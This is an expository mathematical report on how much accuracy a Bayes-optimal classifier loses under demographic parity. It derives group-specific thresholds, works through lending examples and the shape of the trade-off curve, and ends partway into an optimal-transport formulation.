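# The accuracy cost of demographic parity for Bayes-optimal classifiers

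## Bayes risk, demographic parity and the cost between them

Demographic parity is a fairness criterion that requires an automated yes-or-no decision rule to accept the same share of every group. The most accurate rule often violates this criterion, and then any rule that satisfies it makes more mistakes. We can calculate exactly how many more if we know the true probabilities behind the decisions.

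A lender estimates each applicant's chance of repaying a loan and accepts the applicants whose chance is high enough. The applicants come from two groups, and a regulator requires the lender to accept both at equal rates. If the old rule accepted 60% of one group and 30% of the other, the lender now has to accept some people it would have turned away, turn away some it would have accepted, or both, and each changed decision adds a little expected error.

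Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, illustrate the usual notation with just such a lender. An applicant has features x, such as income and education, and belongs to a group a, coded 0 or 1. Group a makes up a share p_a of all applicants. The label Y is 1 if the applicant repays and 0 if not. Most of the theory turns on the score,

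η_a(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = a),

which is the true probability that a person in group a with features x repays. Statisticians call η_a the regression function. A credit model's output is only an estimate of it.

A group's base rate is the share of its members with a positive label, which is also its average score. Its acceptance rate is the share that the classifier (the rule that turns features into a yes or a no) labels positive. The two rates can differ. If every applicant in a group had a score of 0.6, the base rate would be 60%, but a lender that accepts everyone with a score above 0.5 would accept the whole group.

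Misclassification risk, R, is the probability that the predicted label differs from the recorded one. It gives equal weight to lending to someone who defaults and refusing someone who would have repaid. Most lenders would weight these errors differently, but the theory extends easily to unequal weights. The lender in this example knows each applicant's group and may use it, so its classifier is group-aware. A group-blind classifier may use only x.

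### The Bayes classifier

Consider one applicant with score η.

- Accepting is a mistake with probability 1 − η, the chance of default.
- Rejecting is a mistake with probability η, the chance of repayment.
- So accepting is the better choice exactly when 1 − η < η, which means η > 1/2.

The lender's decision on one applicant doesn't affect the chance of error on the next, so making the better choice for each applicant also minimises the total error. This rule is the Bayes classifier. Either decision is equally good for applicants with a score of exactly 1/2.

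Its risk, the Bayes risk R*, follows directly. The Bayes classifier always leaves the smaller of the two error probabilities, and averaging over applicants gives

R* = E[min(η, 1 − η)].

The formula contains no features, so someone with only a list of scores can compute the best achievable error without seeing applicants' incomes or job titles. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) builds on this. The Bayes risk is usually well above zero because the features don't fully determine the outcome. Among applicants with a score of 0.7, for example, three in ten default, and no classifier can tell from the features which ones will.

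It also helps to know what a departure from the Bayes classifier costs. Reversing its decision on an applicant swaps the smaller error probability for the larger, which adds |2η − 1| to the expected error. At a score of 0.52 that is 0.04, almost nothing. At 0.95 it is 0.9, nearly a whole mistake. The risk of any classifier f therefore exceeds the Bayes risk by

R(f) − R* = E[|2η − 1| · 1{f reverses the Bayes decision}],

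where the last factor is 1 for a reversed applicant and 0 for everyone else. Statisticians call this difference the excess risk of f.

In an invented example, the two groups are the same size, and every applicant has a score of either 0.9 or 0.3.

| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Share with score 0.9 | 60% | 30% |
| Share with score 0.3 | 40% | 70% |
| Base rate | 66% | 48% |
| Acceptance rate of the Bayes classifier | 60% | 30% |
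| Error rate of the Bayes classifier | 18% | 24% |

The Bayes risk is the average of the last row, 21%.

### Equal acceptance rates

A classifier with prediction Ŷ satisfies demographic parity if

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0).

This means the prediction is statistically independent of the group. The disparity is the difference between the two sides. The Bayes classifier's disparity, D, is 0.30 in the example. Exact equality can greatly reduce accuracy, so most papers use a relaxed form that allows a disparity up to a tolerance δ in either direction. Setting δ = 0 recovers exact parity.

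Some authors use the ratio of the two acceptance rates instead of their difference. *The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017) treats both measures and calls the ratio the disparate impact factor. American employment guidelines use a ratio of 0.8 as their benchmark. As long as the lender accepts somebody, the difference is zero exactly when the ratio is 1. Away from parity, the two measures can diverge considerably. Acceptance rates of 90% and 80% differ by ten percentage points, as do rates of 20% and 10%, but the ratio is 0.89 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

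The survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) lists other names for demographic parity, including statistical parity, independence, equal acceptance rate and benchmarking. It also describes a weakness it calls "laziness", where an employer could pick men carefully and women at random and still satisfy parity. This is possible because the definition does not include the label Y, so parity constrains the rate at which the lender accepts people from each group but not which people it accepts.

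Two related criteria do involve the true label. Equal opportunity requires the same acceptance rate in each group among people whose true label is positive, here those who would repay. Equalized odds also requires the same acceptance rate in each group among people whose true label is negative.

Demographic parity entered machine learning around 2009 as a problem about accuracy. In *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (2009), Toon Calders and colleagues sought an accurate model whose predictions are independent of a given binary attribute. A year later, Calders and Sicco Verwer adapted naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, to meet the same requirement. In their abstract, reprinted in TU Delft's *Test of Time Award for CYS paper* (2020), they explain that the decisions that produced the labels may have been biased, for instance by gender or racial discrimination.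 Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, start with training data that exhibit unlawful discrimination and seek the most accurate classifier whose predictions on test data do not. This motive is in tension with measuring the cost of parity by errors against the recorded labels, because those labels may be biased.

In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) define demographic parity, which they call statistical parity, "up to bias ε". For a yes-or-no decision, ε is the same as the tolerance δ. They find it attractive that, under exact parity, learning someone's outcome reveals nothing about that person's group. But they consider parity inadequate as a definition of fairness. For example, a firm can satisfy an auditor by inviting enough minority candidates to interview while taking little care to invite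 the strongest ones.

Dwork and colleagues also give an early example of how parity can undermine a decision-maker's objective. A vendor has two loan advertisements and wants to show the one with better terms to people with higher credit scores. Nearly all of a minority group has low scores, and so does an equal number of people from the majority. Suppose the vendor must satisfy parity and also treat people with similar credit alike. Parity requires the low-scoring minority to see the better offer as often as the majority does, and similar treatment then requires the same rate for the low-scoring members of the majority. The vendor essentially has to give everyone the same chance of seeing each advertisement, regardless of credit score. Much of the loss to the vendor comes from the similar-treatment condition, because with parity alone the vendor could still rank people within each group.

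### The cost as an excess risk

Plenty of classifiers satisfy parity. One that tosses a fair coin for each applicant does so perfectly, and it is wrong half the time. So it makes little sense to speak of the accuracy of "a" fair classifier. The useful quantity is the risk of the best one. The cost of parity at tolerance δ is

C(δ) = min{R(f) : |disparity of f| ≤ δ} − R*.

A classifier that attains the minimum is parity-optimal. The trade-off curve is this minimum as a function of δ. Menon and Williamson define the cost in the same way, as the lowest excess risk achievable relative to the solution without a fairness constraint, and stress that it is inherent to the problem rather than to the technique used.

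In the example, the lender has to close a gap of 30 percentage points. It can accept more people from group 0, all of whom have a score of 0.3, which raises the probability of error by |2 × 0.3 − 1| = 0.4 for each person. Or it can reject people from group 1 who have a score of 0.9, which raises it by 0.8 for each person. Accepting more people from group 0 adds less error, and group 0 is half the population, so exact parity raises the lowest possible risk by 0.5 × 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.06, from 21% to 27%. With a tolerance of 0.10, the lender has to close only 20 points of the gap and the risk rises by 0.04, while with a tolerance of 0.30 the risk doesn't rise at all.

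In this calculation, the lender must accept 30% of group 0 from among the 70% who have a score of 0.3, but nothing relevant distinguishes those people from one another. It can do this with a randomised classifier, which assigns each applicant a probability of acceptance, f(x, a), instead of a fixed answer. Here the lender accepts each low-scoring member of group 0 with probability 3/7. If it had to treat everyone with the same score and group identically, it could accept only 0%, 30%, 70% or 100% of group 0, and 0%, 40%, 60% or 100% of group 1. The two groups' acceptance rates would then match only if it accepted nobody or everybody. Accepting everybody has the lower risk, 43%, so a ban on randomisation would raise the accuracy cost from 6 percentage points to 22.

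Without a fairness constraint, randomisation never improves accuracy. Under parity, it matters when many people share a score exactly on the boundary between acceptance and rejection, as happens with coarse features such as an age band or a yes-or-no question. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, prove that the optimal classifier must then randomise on the boundary with specific probabilities. When scores are spread continuously, almost nobody lies exactly on the boundary and a deterministic rule is enough.

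C(δ) is never negative, because the classifiers with disparity at most δ are a subset of all classifiers, and the minimum risk over a subset cannot be lower than the minimum over the whole set. By the same argument, tightening δ never reduces the cost. The cost is zero when the Bayes classifier already meets the tolerance, or when the lender can meet it by changing decisions only for applicants whose score is exactly 1/2, since either decision has the same expected error for them.

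The argument holds only if both minima refer to the same population and labels, and both classifiers have access to the same information. Otherwise, a fairness constraint can raise measured accuracy. A model the lender fitted to a few hundred loans may be far from the Bayes classifier, and a constraint may happen to move it closer. Or the lender may train on one set of labels and measure accuracy on another, as happens when someone later corrects biased records.

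### Three losses that look alike

In practice nobody observes C(δ) directly. A lender sees that its accuracy fell after it imposed parity, and the fall mixes several things together. Let f̂ be the classifier that some procedure produces from the lender's data, let f_∞ be the one that the same procedure would produce from unlimited data, and let R_δ be the lowest risk at tolerance δ. Then

R(f̂) − R* = C(δ) + [R(f_∞) − R_δ] + [R(f̂) − R(f_∞)].

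C(δ) belongs to the population. The first bracket is the fault of the algorithm, and the second comes from having only a finite sample.

Suppose the lender buys software that can produce only deterministic rules. With unlimited data on the population in the table, the lender would find that parity lowers accuracy by 22 points. C(0) accounts for six of those points, and the other sixteen come from the software's restriction to deterministic rules, so more data would not recover them. Real algorithms fail in less obvious ways. Many replace the disparity with a smoother substitute that is easier to optimise, but Menon and Williamson point out that the resulting problem can still be hard to solve, and that a good value of the substitute does not guarantee low disparity in the classifier.

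The sampling loss comes instead from limited data. Even with a sound algorithm, a lender with a thousand past loans has to estimate the scores and how far to move each group's acceptance threshold (the parity-optimal classifier applies a separate threshold to each group). Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity*, separate this loss from the one that remains "even with infinite data". They find that having to estimate the thresholds sometimes makes learning harder. If the Bayes classifier already meets the tolerance, however, the lender has no thresholds to move and learning is no harder than usual.

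A classifier that violates demographic parity can have a lower risk than the best classifier that satisfies it. In the example, a rule with a disparity of 0.10 can reach a risk of 25%, while the best rule with no disparity has a risk of 27%. A learned classifier that exceeds the allowed disparity can therefore appear to have negative excess risk relative to the best classifier within the limit, so a fair comparison has to penalize the extra disparity.

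Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, divide discrimination into two kinds. Aleatoric discrimination is the limit set by the data distribution, which they measure by the best performance a classifier could achieve under the fairness constraint with unlimited data and computing power. Epistemic discrimination is everything beyond that limit, including the effects of both poor algorithms and missing knowledge. This division is enough for judging a finished model, but less helpful for deciding whether to collect more data or change the method.

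Studies most often report the accuracy cost of fairness as the accuracy of an ordinary trained model minus that of a constrained one. This difference does not isolate any of these losses. It can be larger or smaller than C(δ) because the ordinary model also has excess risk. Comparing the constrained model with the Bayes risk is safer, because its excess risk is at least C(δ) if the model actually meets the tolerance.

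## The most accurate classifier under parity, and the error it adds

Suppose a lender has to accept half of group 1 to satisfy demographic parity. It makes the fewest mistakes by taking the half with the highest scores, because swapping an accepted applicant for a rejected one with a higher score lowers the expected error and leaves the acceptance rate unchanged. The same holds in group 0. The best classifier therefore accepts everyone in group 1 who scores above a threshold θ_1 and everyone in group 0 who scores above a threshold θ_0.

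Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) applied this argument to pretrial detention in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*. The label is 1 if a defendant would commit a violent crime if released, and a positive decision means detention. They proved that, among rules that detain the same share of every racial group, the best one detains people whose risk exceeds a threshold specific to their group. The theorem does not specify the thresholds. With two groups, a court can reach parity by raising one threshold, lowering the other or moving both, and some of these choices cause far more errors than others.

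### Deriving the thresholds

Take a person with score η whom the classifier accepts with probability f(x, a), or f for short. The decision is wrong with probability

f(1 − η) + (1 − f)η = η + (1 − 2η)f.

Averaging over the population gives the risk:

R(f) = E[η] + E[(1 − 2η)f].

The first term doesn't depend on the classifier. The disparity is also an average over applicants:

disparity(f) = E[w f], where w = (2a − 1)/p_a.

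The factor 2a − 1 is +1 for group 1 and −1 for group 0, because accepting someone from group 1 widens the gap and accepting someone from group 0 narrows it. Dividing by p_a accounts for group size. In a population of 1,000 with 200 people in group 1, one more acceptance raises the acceptance rate by 1/200 in group 1 but by only 1/800 in group 0.

Both expressions are linear in f, so each applicant contributes separately and in proportion to their chance of acceptance. Zeng and colleagues (2024) build their whole theory on this property, which equal opportunity also has.

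Now assume that the Bayes classifier accepts group 1 at the higher rate, so D > 0, and that the tolerance δ is below D. The lender wants the lowest risk with a disparity of at most δ. The usual method is to put a price t on disparity, called a Lagrange multiplier, and to minimise the total

R(f) + t · disparity(f) = E[η] + E[(1 − 2η + tw)f].

With the constraint replaced by a price, the lender can again decide about applicants one at a time. It lowers the total by accepting anyone for whom 1 − 2η + tw is negative. Rearranged, the rule is

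accept if η_a(x) > 1/2 + (2a − 1)t/(2p_a).

The two thresholds are therefore θ_1 = 1/2 + t/(2p_1) and θ_0 = 1/2 − t/(2p_0). Setting t = 0 gives the Bayes classifier. A positive t makes the lender stricter with group 1 and more lenient with group 0. If the Bayes classifier favours group 0 instead, t is negative and the shifts reverse.

It remains to check that this rule also solves the original problem. Choose t ≥ 0 so that the threshold rule, f_t, has a disparity of exactly δ. Since f_t minimises the priced total, any other classifier f has a total at least as large, which means

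R(f) − R(f_t) ≥ t · [δ − disparity(f)].

If f meets the tolerance, the right-hand side is zero or more, so f can't have a lower risk than f_t.

### The link to hypothesis testing

The proof has the same structure as the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests. A statistician chooses which observations will lead the test to reject a hypothesis. Each added observation raises the test's power, the chance of rejecting the hypothesis when it is false, but also raises the false-alarm rate, the chance of rejecting it when it is true. The lemma shows that, for a fixed false-alarm rate, the most powerful test includes exactly the observations that add enough power per unit of false alarm.

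In the lender's problem, the observations are applicants. Accepting an applicant instead of rejecting them adds 2η − 1 to the expected number of correct decisions and w to the disparity, so the lender accepts when 2η − 1 exceeds t times w. Unlike a false-alarm rate, which can only go up as the list grows, the disparity goes down when the lender accepts someone from group 0. The lender will accept such a person even at an expected loss in accuracy, as long as the loss is below t/p_0. Zeng and colleagues therefore use a generalised version of the lemma that allows negative contributions.

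### Finding t

The lender has two thresholds to set but only one unknown. Write S_a(θ) for the share of group a with a score above θ. The disparity of the threshold rule is then

S_1(1/2 + t/(2p_1)) − S_0(1/2 − t/(2p_0)).

As t rises, the first term can only shrink and the second can only grow, so the disparity never increases. The risk never decreases as t rises from zero, so the lender should use the smallest t that brings the disparity down to δ.

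Bisection finds t quickly. The lender tries a value in the middle of the possible range, keeps the upper half if the disparity is still too large and the lower half otherwise, and repeats. Ten rounds narrow the range by a factor of about a thousand. Sharma and colleagues show that t never has to exceed the larger group's share of the population, though the smaller group's share is enough. When t reaches the smaller group's share, that group's threshold is 0 or 1, so the lender accepts everyone in it or nobody, and the original gap has closed or reversed.

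The scores stay the same throughout the search, so a lender can move along the whole range of tolerances without retraining its model, as Menon and Williamson point out. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) uses the same one-parameter family of rules but applies the thresholds to log-odds, log(η/(1 − η)), instead of probabilities. The decisions are the same because log-odds rise with the score.

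When many people share a score, the search may not hit δ exactly. In the earlier example with scores of 0.9 and 0.3, the disparity jumps from 0.30 to −0.40 as t passes 0.2, so the lender can reach exact parity only by randomising decisions for applicants on the boundary.

### Why the thresholds average one half

Multiplying each threshold by its group's share and adding the results makes t cancel:

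p_1θ_1 + p_0θ_0 = 1/2.

So the thresholds under parity still average 1/2 across the population, whatever the tolerance and whatever the distribution of scores.

Suppose the lender raises both acceptance rates by the same small amount. The disparity doesn't change, and the newly accepted people come from the two groups in proportion to their size, with scores just below θ_1 and θ_0. Their average score is p_1θ_1 + p_0θ_0. If that is above 1/2, the lender gains accuracy by accepting them, and if it is below 1/2, the lender gains accuracy by cutting both rates instead. The average must therefore equal 1/2 for the most accurate classifier under parity. Corbett-Davies and colleagues derive the equivalent condition for detention, where the marginal person detained has a probability c of reoffending and c is the cost of detaining someone, measured in crimes prevented.

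The condition also settles a doubt about the rule raised in Chen's 2022 paper, *A short note on the algorithmic fairness*. Chen compares moving both thresholds by the same distance with the size-dependent shifts in Zeng and colleagues' 2022 paper, and notes that the best rule overall may be neither of them. Chen then lets the thresholds move independently, by t_1 and t_0, and writes down the added risk, but finds it unclear whether the minimum has a simple form, since it seems to depend on both score distributions.

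If the lender raises θ_1 slightly to lower the disparity by a small amount ε, it rejects an additional share ε of group 1, or p_1ε of the population. Each of these rejections adds 2t_1 to the expected error, for a total of 2p_1t_1ε. Lowering θ_0 to close the gap by the same amount adds 2p_0t_0ε. At the optimum these must be equal, since otherwise the lender could reduce the error by shifting some of the adjustment to the group where it adds less. Hence p_1t_1 = p_0t_0, which is the size-dependent rule. The score distributions determine how far the thresholds have to move in total, but the ratio of the two shifts depends only on the group sizes. If group 1 is a fifth of the population, its threshold moves four times as far as the other group's. When the groups are the same size, the shifts are equal and Chen's two candidates coincide.

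The same reasoning applies to more than two groups. Zeng and colleagues show that, under exact parity, group a's threshold is 1/2 + t_a/(2p_a), where the t_a sum to zero, so the weighted average is again 1/2. If false acceptances and false rejections have unequal costs, the average is instead the threshold the lender would use without a fairness constraint.

### Who proved what

Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved in 2017 that threshold rules are optimal under exact parity, and added that these rules remain optimal when parity holds only approximately.

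Menon and Williamson worked out the approximate case the same year and published it in 2018 as *The cost of fairness in binary classification*. They express both error and unfairness as cost-sensitive risks, which are error rates that weight false positives and false negatives differently. For the difference in acceptance rates, their group-aware result gives thresholds of 1/2 + λp_0 and 1/2 − λp_1, which are the thresholds derived above with t = 2p_0p_1λ. They give no explicit formula for λ in terms of a chosen tolerance, so the user has to tune it.

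*Leveraging Labeled and Unlabeled Data for Consistent Fair Binary Classification* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2019) gives explicit thresholds for exact equal opportunity. That criterion counts only people with positive labels, so accepting someone affects the disparity in proportion to their score, and the correction multiplies the score instead of shifting the threshold by a fixed amount. Schreuder and Chzhen's *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) gives the thresholds for exact demographic parity. Its classifier may decline to decide about some people, and ordinary classification is the case in which it never declines.

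In 2022, Zeng and colleagues gave an explicit equation for t at any tolerance, without assuming that scores are continuously distributed. Their 2024 paper extends the argument to every linear measure of disparity and analyses the trade-off curve. Two slips in the later paper can confuse readers. Theorem 4.2 yields the rule with 2p_a in the denominator, but Corollary 4.3, which applies the theorem to demographic parity, drops the 2. The introduction also swaps the results of the 2019 and 2021 papers, although the table of earlier work lists them correctly.

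### The error from changed decisions

Parity changes the decision only for people whose scores lie between 1/2 and their group's new threshold. Each of them adds |2η − 1| to the expected error, as with any departure from the Bayes classifier. Let h_a(s) be the density of scores in group a, so that the share of the group with scores in a narrow band around s is h_a(s) times the width of the band. When D > 0, the cost of parity is

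C(δ) = p_1 ∫ (2s − 1) h_1(s) ds + p_0 ∫ (1 − 2s) h_0(s) ds,

where the first integral runs from 1/2 to θ_1 and the second from θ_0 to 1/2. The first term counts the errors from rejecting people in group 1 who would probably have repaid, and the second those from accepting people in group 0 who will probably default. Another form of the same cost treats it as a distance between the groups' score distributions.

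Menon and Williamson's Proposition 9 generalizes this integral. Their formula has |η − 1/2| where this one has |2η − 1|, because their cost-sensitive risk with equal weights is half the misclassification risk.

### A worked example

Suppose two groups are of equal size. Scores are spread evenly between 0.2 and 1 in group 1, and between 0 and 0.8 in group 0. The base rates are 60% in group 1 and 40% in group 0. Both densities are 1/0.8 = 1.25 wherever they are not zero.

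The Bayes classifier accepts scores above 0.5. It accepts 1.25 × 0.5 = 0.625 of group 1 and 1.25 × 0.3 = 0.375 of group 0, so D = 0.25. In group 1, it errs with probability η on scores from 0.2 to 0.5 and with probability 1 − η on scores from 0.5 to 1. Integrating these probabilities over their ranges gives 0.105 and 0.125, so the group's error rate is 1.25 × (0.105 + 0.125) = 0.2875. Group 0's scores mirror group 1's around 0.5, so its error rate is the same, and the Bayes risk is 0.2875.

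Since p_1 = p_0 = 1/2, the thresholds are 0.5 + t and 0.5 − t. Moving them by t lowers group 1's acceptance rate by 1.25t and raises group 0's by 1.25t, which leaves a disparity of 0.25 − 2.5t. Setting this equal to δ gives

t = 0.4(0.25 − δ).

For exact parity, t = 0.1. The thresholds are 0.6 and 0.4, and the lender accepts half of each group.

To find the cost, let u be the distance of a score from 0.5. Each reversed decision adds 2u, and u runs from 0 to t with density 1.25 in each group. The integral of 2u × 1.25 from 0 to t is 1.25t². Both groups contribute this amount and each is half the population, so the total is also 1.25t². Substituting for t,

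C(δ) = 0.2(0.25 − δ)².

Exact parity costs 0.0125 and raises the risk from 0.2875 to 0.30.

| Disparity allowed | Thresholds (group 1, group 0) | Acceptance rates (group 1, group 0) | Added risk | Added by the latest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50, 0.50 | 62.5%, 37.5% | 0 | – |
| 0.20 | 0.52, 0.48 | 60%, 40% | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 0.15 | 0.54, 0.46 | 57.5%, 42.5% | 0.0020 | 0.0015 |
| 0.10 | 0.56, 0.44 | 55%, 45% | 0.0045 | 0.0025 |
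| 0.05 | 0.58, 0.42 | 52.5%, 47.5% | 0.0080 | 0.0035 |
| 0 | 0.60, 0.40 | 50%, 50% | 0.0125 | 0.0045 |

Among 1,000 applicants, exact parity reverses 125 of the Bayes classifier's decisions. This corrects about 56 wrong decisions but makes about 69 right ones wrong, for a net increase of 12.5 errors. The increase is small because the lender's original decisions about these applicants were only slightly more accurate than guessing.

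The lender could also satisfy parity by changing only one group's threshold, but this would double the added risk. Keeping group 0's threshold at 0.5 and raising group 1's to 0.7 brings both acceptance rates to 37.5% and adds 0.025 to the risk. Keeping group 1's threshold at 0.5 and lowering group 0's to 0.3 adds the same amount. These pairs of thresholds average 0.6 and 0.4, so both violate the condition that the average be 1/2.

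### The shape of the trade-off curve

In the table, removing the last five points of disparity adds nine times as much error as removing the first five. The lender first changes decisions for people with scores close to 0.5, where either decision is almost equally good. To reduce the disparity further, it has to change decisions for people whose scores are further from 0.5, and each of those changes adds more error.

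This pattern is general. Menon and Williamson prove that the trade-off curve is convex, as do Zeng and colleagues, so removing each further unit of disparity adds at least as much risk as removing the one before. One proof mixes the best classifier at a tolerance of 0 with the best at 0.20, choosing between them with equal probability for each applicant. Because risk and disparity are linear, the mixture has a disparity of at most 0.10 and a risk halfway between the two. The best classifier at 0.10 can't be worse than this mixture, so the curve never rises above a straight line between two of its points. In the example, the mixture adds 0.0065 to the Bayes risk, and the best classifier at 0.10 adds 0.0045.

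The quantity t is the slope of the curve. Zeng and colleagues show that tightening the tolerance from δ_2 to δ_1 adds at least t(δ_2) × (δ_2 − δ_1) to the risk and at most t(δ_1) × (δ_2 − δ_1), where t(δ) is the value of t at tolerance δ. When the tolerance in the example falls from five percentage points to zero, these bounds are 0.004 and 0.005, and the actual increase is 0.0045. A lender at exact parity can therefore use t to estimate how much error it would remove by allowing a little disparity. Here t is 0.1, so allowing one percentage point of disparity would remove about a tenth of a percentage point of error.

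Because the added error is convex in the amount of disparity removed, removing half of the disparity adds at most half as much error as removing all of it. Computing this bound requires only the error added by exact parity, not the score distributions. In the example, removing half of the disparity adds a quarter as much error.

A convex curve can be a straight line, as in the earlier example with scores of 0.9 and 0.3. Nobody there has a score near 1/2, and every reversal involves someone in group 0 with a score of 0.3, so the error rises at a constant rate of 0.2 per unit of disparity removed.

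The result also depends on the measure of disparity. Menon and Williamson caution that their convexity proof does not apply to the ratio of acceptance rates.

### When parity is free

Parity adds no error at any tolerance of |D| or more. Menon and Williamson's Proposition 8 relates the size of this range to the probability of a positive label given a person's features, η(x), and the probability of belonging to group 1 given those features, written here as q(x).

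Menon and Williamson measure fairness by the error made when guessing applicants' groups from the lender's decisions alone. Every accepted applicant is guessed to be in group 1 and every rejected applicant in group 0. This error rises as the classifier gets closer to parity, so a higher value means less disparity, whereas a higher δ means more.

The guesses can be poor for two reasons. The features may contain little information about group membership, in which case no classifier that uses them can have a large disparity. Or the features may reveal the group while the lender's decisions follow something else. Menon and Williamson call the second case disalignment. In terms of acceptance rates, and for D ≥ 0, their result amounts to

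D = D_max − E[|q(X) − p_1| · 1{disagreement}]/(p_0p_1).

Here D_max is the largest disparity that any classifier could produce from the same features. The indicator is 1 for people who are more likely than average to belong to group 1 but will probably default, and for people who are less likely than average to belong to it but will probably repay. The more such people there are, and the more clearly their features reveal their group, the smaller D is and the more tolerances there are at which parity adds no error.

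When the features include the group, q(x) is always 0 or 1, and D_max is 1. The formula then reduces to one minus the share of group 1 that the Bayes classifier rejects, minus the share of group 0 that it accepts. In the uniform example that is 1 − 0.375 − 0.375 = 0.25, as before.

Menon and Williamson illustrate this with a single feature x, spread evenly between −1 and 1. Everyone with x above 0 has a positive label and nobody else does. Group 1 is everyone above a cut-off, which Menon and Williamson vary. If the cut-off is 0, the label and the group coincide, so the Bayes classifier accepts all of group 1 and none of group 0. D is then 1, and only a constraint that rules nothing out adds no error. Moving the cut-off to 0.5 puts some people with positive labels into group 0. D falls to 2/3, and the error added by exact parity falls from 0.5 to about 0.17. The trade-off is a straight line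 for every cut-off, because every score is 0 or 1 and each reversal adds one full mistake.

They then replace the all-or-nothing scores with a smooth function, η(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which puts all scores between about 0.27 and 0.73. The curve now bends, because reversing decisions near x = 0 adds little error. With the cut-off at 0, the Bayes classifier makes the same decisions as before and D is still 1, but exact parity adds only about 0.06 to the error instead of 0.5. Disalignment at the Bayes threshold therefore determines where the added error begins, while how fast it grows depends on how far the affected people's scores are from 1/2.

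### An approximation for small disparities

When the lender has to remove only a little disparity, the added error depends almost entirely on the scores near 1/2. The approximation below is this report's own calculation, not a result from the papers above.

Let g_a be the density of scores in group a at exactly 1/2, so g_a = h_a(1/2). If t is small, the density hardly changes between 1/2 and the new threshold. Group 1's threshold moves by t/(2p_1), which lowers its acceptance rate by about g_1t/(2p_1). Group 0's acceptance rate rises by about g_0t/(2p_0). Together these changes have to remove D − δ, so

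t ≈ 2(D − δ)/(g_0/p_0 + g_1/p_1).

Because t is the slope of the trade-off curve, adding up t from D down to δ gives the cost:

C(δ) ≈ (D − δ)²/(g_0/p_0 + g_1/p_1).

In the uniform example, g_0 = g_1 = 1.25 and the denominator is 2.5 + 2.5 = 5. The formula gives 0.2(0.25 − δ)², which is exact because the densities are constant over the range the thresholds cross.

Because the disparity is squared, halving a small disparity instead of eliminating it avoids about three quarters of the added error. The denominator means that parity adds little error when many people have scores near 1/2, since the lender can then find enough borderline applicants without moving the thresholds far.

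The formula becomes unreliable when the thresholds have to move far enough for the densities to change. The true cost is higher than the formula gives if scores become scarcer away from 1/2, because the thresholds must then move further, and lower if scores become more common. Suppose that two groups of equal size have a density of 0.25 within 0.1 of 1/2 and a density of 2 just beyond that, and that D is again 0.25. The formula gives a cost of 0.0625 for exact parity, but the thresholds move by only 0.15 and the true cost is 0.0275, less than half as much. Scores follow this pattern when the features predict the label well for most people, so that few applicants are borderline.

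The formula is undefined if neither group has any scores near 1/2, because its denominator is then zero. The true added error is still finite and is linear at first, as with the scores of 0.9 and 0.3. The formula also fails if a sizeable share of a group has a score of exactly 1/2, since the region with no added error then extends below D.

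## The cost as a distance between score distributions

A second formula gives the same accuracy loss without using thresholds. A group's scores are spread between 0 and 1, while the lender's decisions are all at 0 (rejected) or 1 (accepted). The group's error rate is the minimum average distance the scores have to move to match the distribution of decisions.

### Optimal transport

Optimal transport is the branch of mathematics that looks for the cheapest way to reshape one distribution into another. Moving an amount m of sand over a distance d takes m × d units of work. A transport plan specifies how much sand goes from each point of the old pile to each point of the new one, and it has to use all the sand and build exactly the new pile. Probabilists call such a plan a coupling, because it amounts to a joint distribution of a starting point S and an end point Z. The Wasserstein-1 distance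 between two distributions μ and ν is the work under the cheapest plan:

W_1(μ, ν) = min E|S − Z|,

where the minimum runs over all couplings in which S has distribution μ and Z has distribution ν. Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, gives its other name, the Earth Mover distance, and a formula for distributions on a line:

W_1(μ, ν) = ∫ |Q_μ(t) − Q_ν(t)| dt, with t running from 0 to 1.

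Here Q_μ(t) is the quantile function, the point with a share t of the distribution μ below it. The formula works because, on a line, changing the order of two loads of sand never saves work, so the lowest sand in the old pile can go to the lowest place in the new one, and so on upwards.

In group 0 of the two-score example, 30% of people have a score of 0.9 and 70% have a score of 0.3. The following steps turn this pile into one with 60% of the sand at 1 and 40% at 0, using the least total movement.

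| Share moved | From | To | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.9 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 30% | 0.3 | 1 | 0.21 |
| 40% | 0.3 | 0 | 0.12 |

The total, 0.36, is the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two piles.

### Error rates as distances

Each row of the table also describes a set of applicants. For an applicant with score s, acceptance is wrong with probability 1 − s and rejection with probability s. If y is the decision, with 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the probability of error is |s − y|, the distance between the score and the decision.

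Let r_a be the distribution of scores in group a, and let B_q be the distribution with a share q at 1 and the rest at 0. A classifier that accepts a share q of the group corresponds to a transport plan from r_a to B_q, and its error rate in the group is the average distance that the plan moves a score. Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022), in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, prove that every such plan also corresponds to a classifier, possibly a randomised one. The lowest error rate in group a at acceptance rate q is therefore W_1(r_a, B_q).

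In the table, q is 0.6 and the lowest error rate is 36%. The plan sends some of the sand at 0.3 to each end, which corresponds to the lender's randomised decisions about applicants with that score in the earlier calculation.

The plan that moves scores the shortest average distance always sends the highest scores to 1, so it is equivalent to the threshold rule. If the lender may choose q freely for each group, each score moves to whichever of 0 or 1 is nearer, and the average distance moved is the group's Bayes error rate.

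### A common acceptance rate

Exact parity forces the lender to use the same q in every group. The lowest possible risk is then

min over q of Σ_a p_a W_1(r_a, B_q).

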